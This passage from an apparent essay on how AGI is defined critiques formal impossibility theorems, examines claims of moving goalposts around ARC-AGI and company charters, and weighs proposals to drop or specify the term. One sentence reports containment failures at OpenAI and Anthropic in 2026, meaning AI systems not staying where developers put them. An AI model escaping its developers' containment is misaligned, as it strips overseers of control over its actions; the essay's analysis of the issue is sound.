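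The abstract then claims that "arbitrarily small" changes to the mix can stop a system from being AGI, but the theorem covers only changes larger than δ. Suppose a system fails 1 percent of its tasks and may fail 5 percent. Replacing 1 percent of the mix with a task it always fails raises its failure rate to about 2 percent, so it still passes. You'd have to replace slightly more than 4 percent to make it fall short. Only a system already exactly at the limit could lose its status after an arbitrarily small change. There is a similar mistake in the theorem that a system isn't robust if some alteration makes it do noticeably worse on any share of the tasks. The proof works only if δ is zero, so that no such losses are allowed.

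The most ambitious claim is that no computer program can certify AGI without error. Majumdar derives this from Rice's theorem, which says, roughly, that no program can always determine whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property. The theorem covers programs that may run forever, but Majumdar's agents have limited resources. If there are finitely many tasks and a time limit on each, an examiner can in principle run them all. With infinitely many tasks, a version of the result may well hold, but it would need a different proof. It would also rule out only methods that are never wrong about any possible agent. An examiner who accepts a small margin of error could test a system on 1,000 tasks drawn at random from the agreed mix. If the system passed about 95 percent of them, the standard error would be around 0.7 percentage points.

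Majumdar concludes that strong claims of AGI are undefined unless the tasks and resources are specified, and that predicting a date for AGI is a category error. The advice to specify them is good, but the conclusion is too strong. A car's fuel consumption also depends on the road and the speed, and regulators dealt with this by choosing a standard test drive. The theorems don't explain why AI researchers haven't chosen a standard set of tasks. When people do specify their tasks, they often argue about whether those were the right ones, and this disagreement again reflects their different values and purposes.

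### Moving the goalposts

Sceptics and companies accuse each other of moving the goalposts, which is hard to judge because people disagree about what the original standard was. Some early expectations were very high. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". Minsky was making a prediction rather than defining AGI, but it shows that sceptics didn't invent the demand for physical and social skills after chatbots became good at exams.

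Other demands do go beyond Gubrud's original 1997 definition, which didn't require consciousness. The Hornet, a newsletter for business leaders, divides AGI into four thresholds and considers only the first met: reasoning, acting in the world, having an inner life, and behaving socially and morally. Keeping the four separate is harmless, but anyone who won't call a machine AGI until it is conscious requires more than Gubrud did.

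The best-documented case of raising the standard is the harder second set of puzzles that Chollet's group made after brute force beat the first. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the group explained its reasons publicly, gave the new test its own version number and applied it only to future results. The drawback is that scores on the two versions can't be compared directly. ARC Prize's later refusal to call Astra AGI didn't change the standard, because it had already said that a perfect score wouldn't be proof of AGI.

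OpenAI is an example of a company lowering its standard for AGI. When Brockman welcomed the AGI era, the published results for Astra didn't cover most of the economically valuable work that the company's Charter requires. The Hornet commends him for admitting that the term is fuzzy, and he did avoid a formal declaration. But he got the publicity of using the term without having to show that Astra met OpenAI's own test.

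Companies can also set a goal beyond AGI. Fletcher and Khan observe that Sam Altman increasingly talks about superintelligence instead of AGI, and that Microsoft treats AGI as a stage on the way to what it calls "humanist superintelligence". A company with a distant goal can present each new product as a step towards it, while harder questions, such as who is liable for mistakes, remain unanswered.

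Changing a test after seeing the results is sometimes justified. A school that discovers pupils had the exam questions in advance should write a new exam, but it shouldn't do so merely because it dislikes who came top. It needs evidence of a leak that would convince someone who didn't care who won, and it should announce the new rules before anyone sits the new exam. By this standard, Chollet had a good reason to replace his puzzles, because he didn't want to measure brute force. A critic who relies on a benchmark until a model passes it, then stops mentioning it, has no such reason.

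The same standard can justify making a test easier. OpenAI complained that the standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 made its models forget their reasoning, and the complaint was fair regardless of who benefited from it.

### What to do about the word

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against treating AGI as a milestone. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, whose explosion was unmistakable and whose effects were immediate. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, and point out that even the Industrial Revolution brought average growth of less than 3 percent a year. They therefore think an announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act differently.

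This wasn't entirely true when they wrote it in May 2025, since an announcement could still have changed Microsoft's rights. But the companies had created that consequence themselves and could remove it. A more serious objection concerns safety. In AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings, and argue that people can choose how much power to give it. The Hornet mentions containment failures at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026. If developers can't always keep a system where they put it, its capability matters even before anyone gives it power. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that AI might begin to improve itself rapidly, and want early warning of it. They reply that no definition of AGI captures this, which seems right. The objection is a good reason to watch for particular dangerous abilities,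 but doing so doesn't require the word AGI.

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues proposed in 2025 that researchers drop AGI as a goal. The best objection is that Goertzel's loose label brought together people who had kept quiet about their ambitions. If everyone had pursued only precise goals, such as diagnosing a particular disease, they might have built only narrow systems. Researchers could keep the ambition but be more specific by aiming at transfer or continual learning.

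Replacing the single threshold with levels or a profile preserves more information and suits systems with uneven abilities. But a scheme with six levels has five boundaries to dispute instead of one, and anyone who needs a yes or no, such as a judge, still has to choose one of them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* scores the main definitions on whether outsiders could run the test, whether it requires breadth, whether its position on autonomy is clear, whether it specifies a comparison group, and whether results stay comparable over time. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition and Chollet's get full marks on three of the five criteria, Morris and colleagues' levels on two, and the Charter on none. One person assigned these marks, and nobody has checked whether other assessors would agree.

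The paper's remedy is to require anyone who claims to have built AGI to specify the definition, the tasks, the comparison group and the rule for success. They would also have to disclose who wrote the definition, who benefits, who certifies the result and who can change the rules. If they had to do all this before testing, outsiders could check the claim without first agreeing on what AGI is.

A company could still pick a definition that it already knows its model will meet. If it privately tries 20 unrelated definitions, and the model has a 10 percent chance of meeting each, the chance that the model meets at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. The company could then announce that definition before a public test and pass. To prevent this, it would have to name the definition before it finished training the model. Even then, if the model failed, the company could argue the following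 year that a different definition was the right one.
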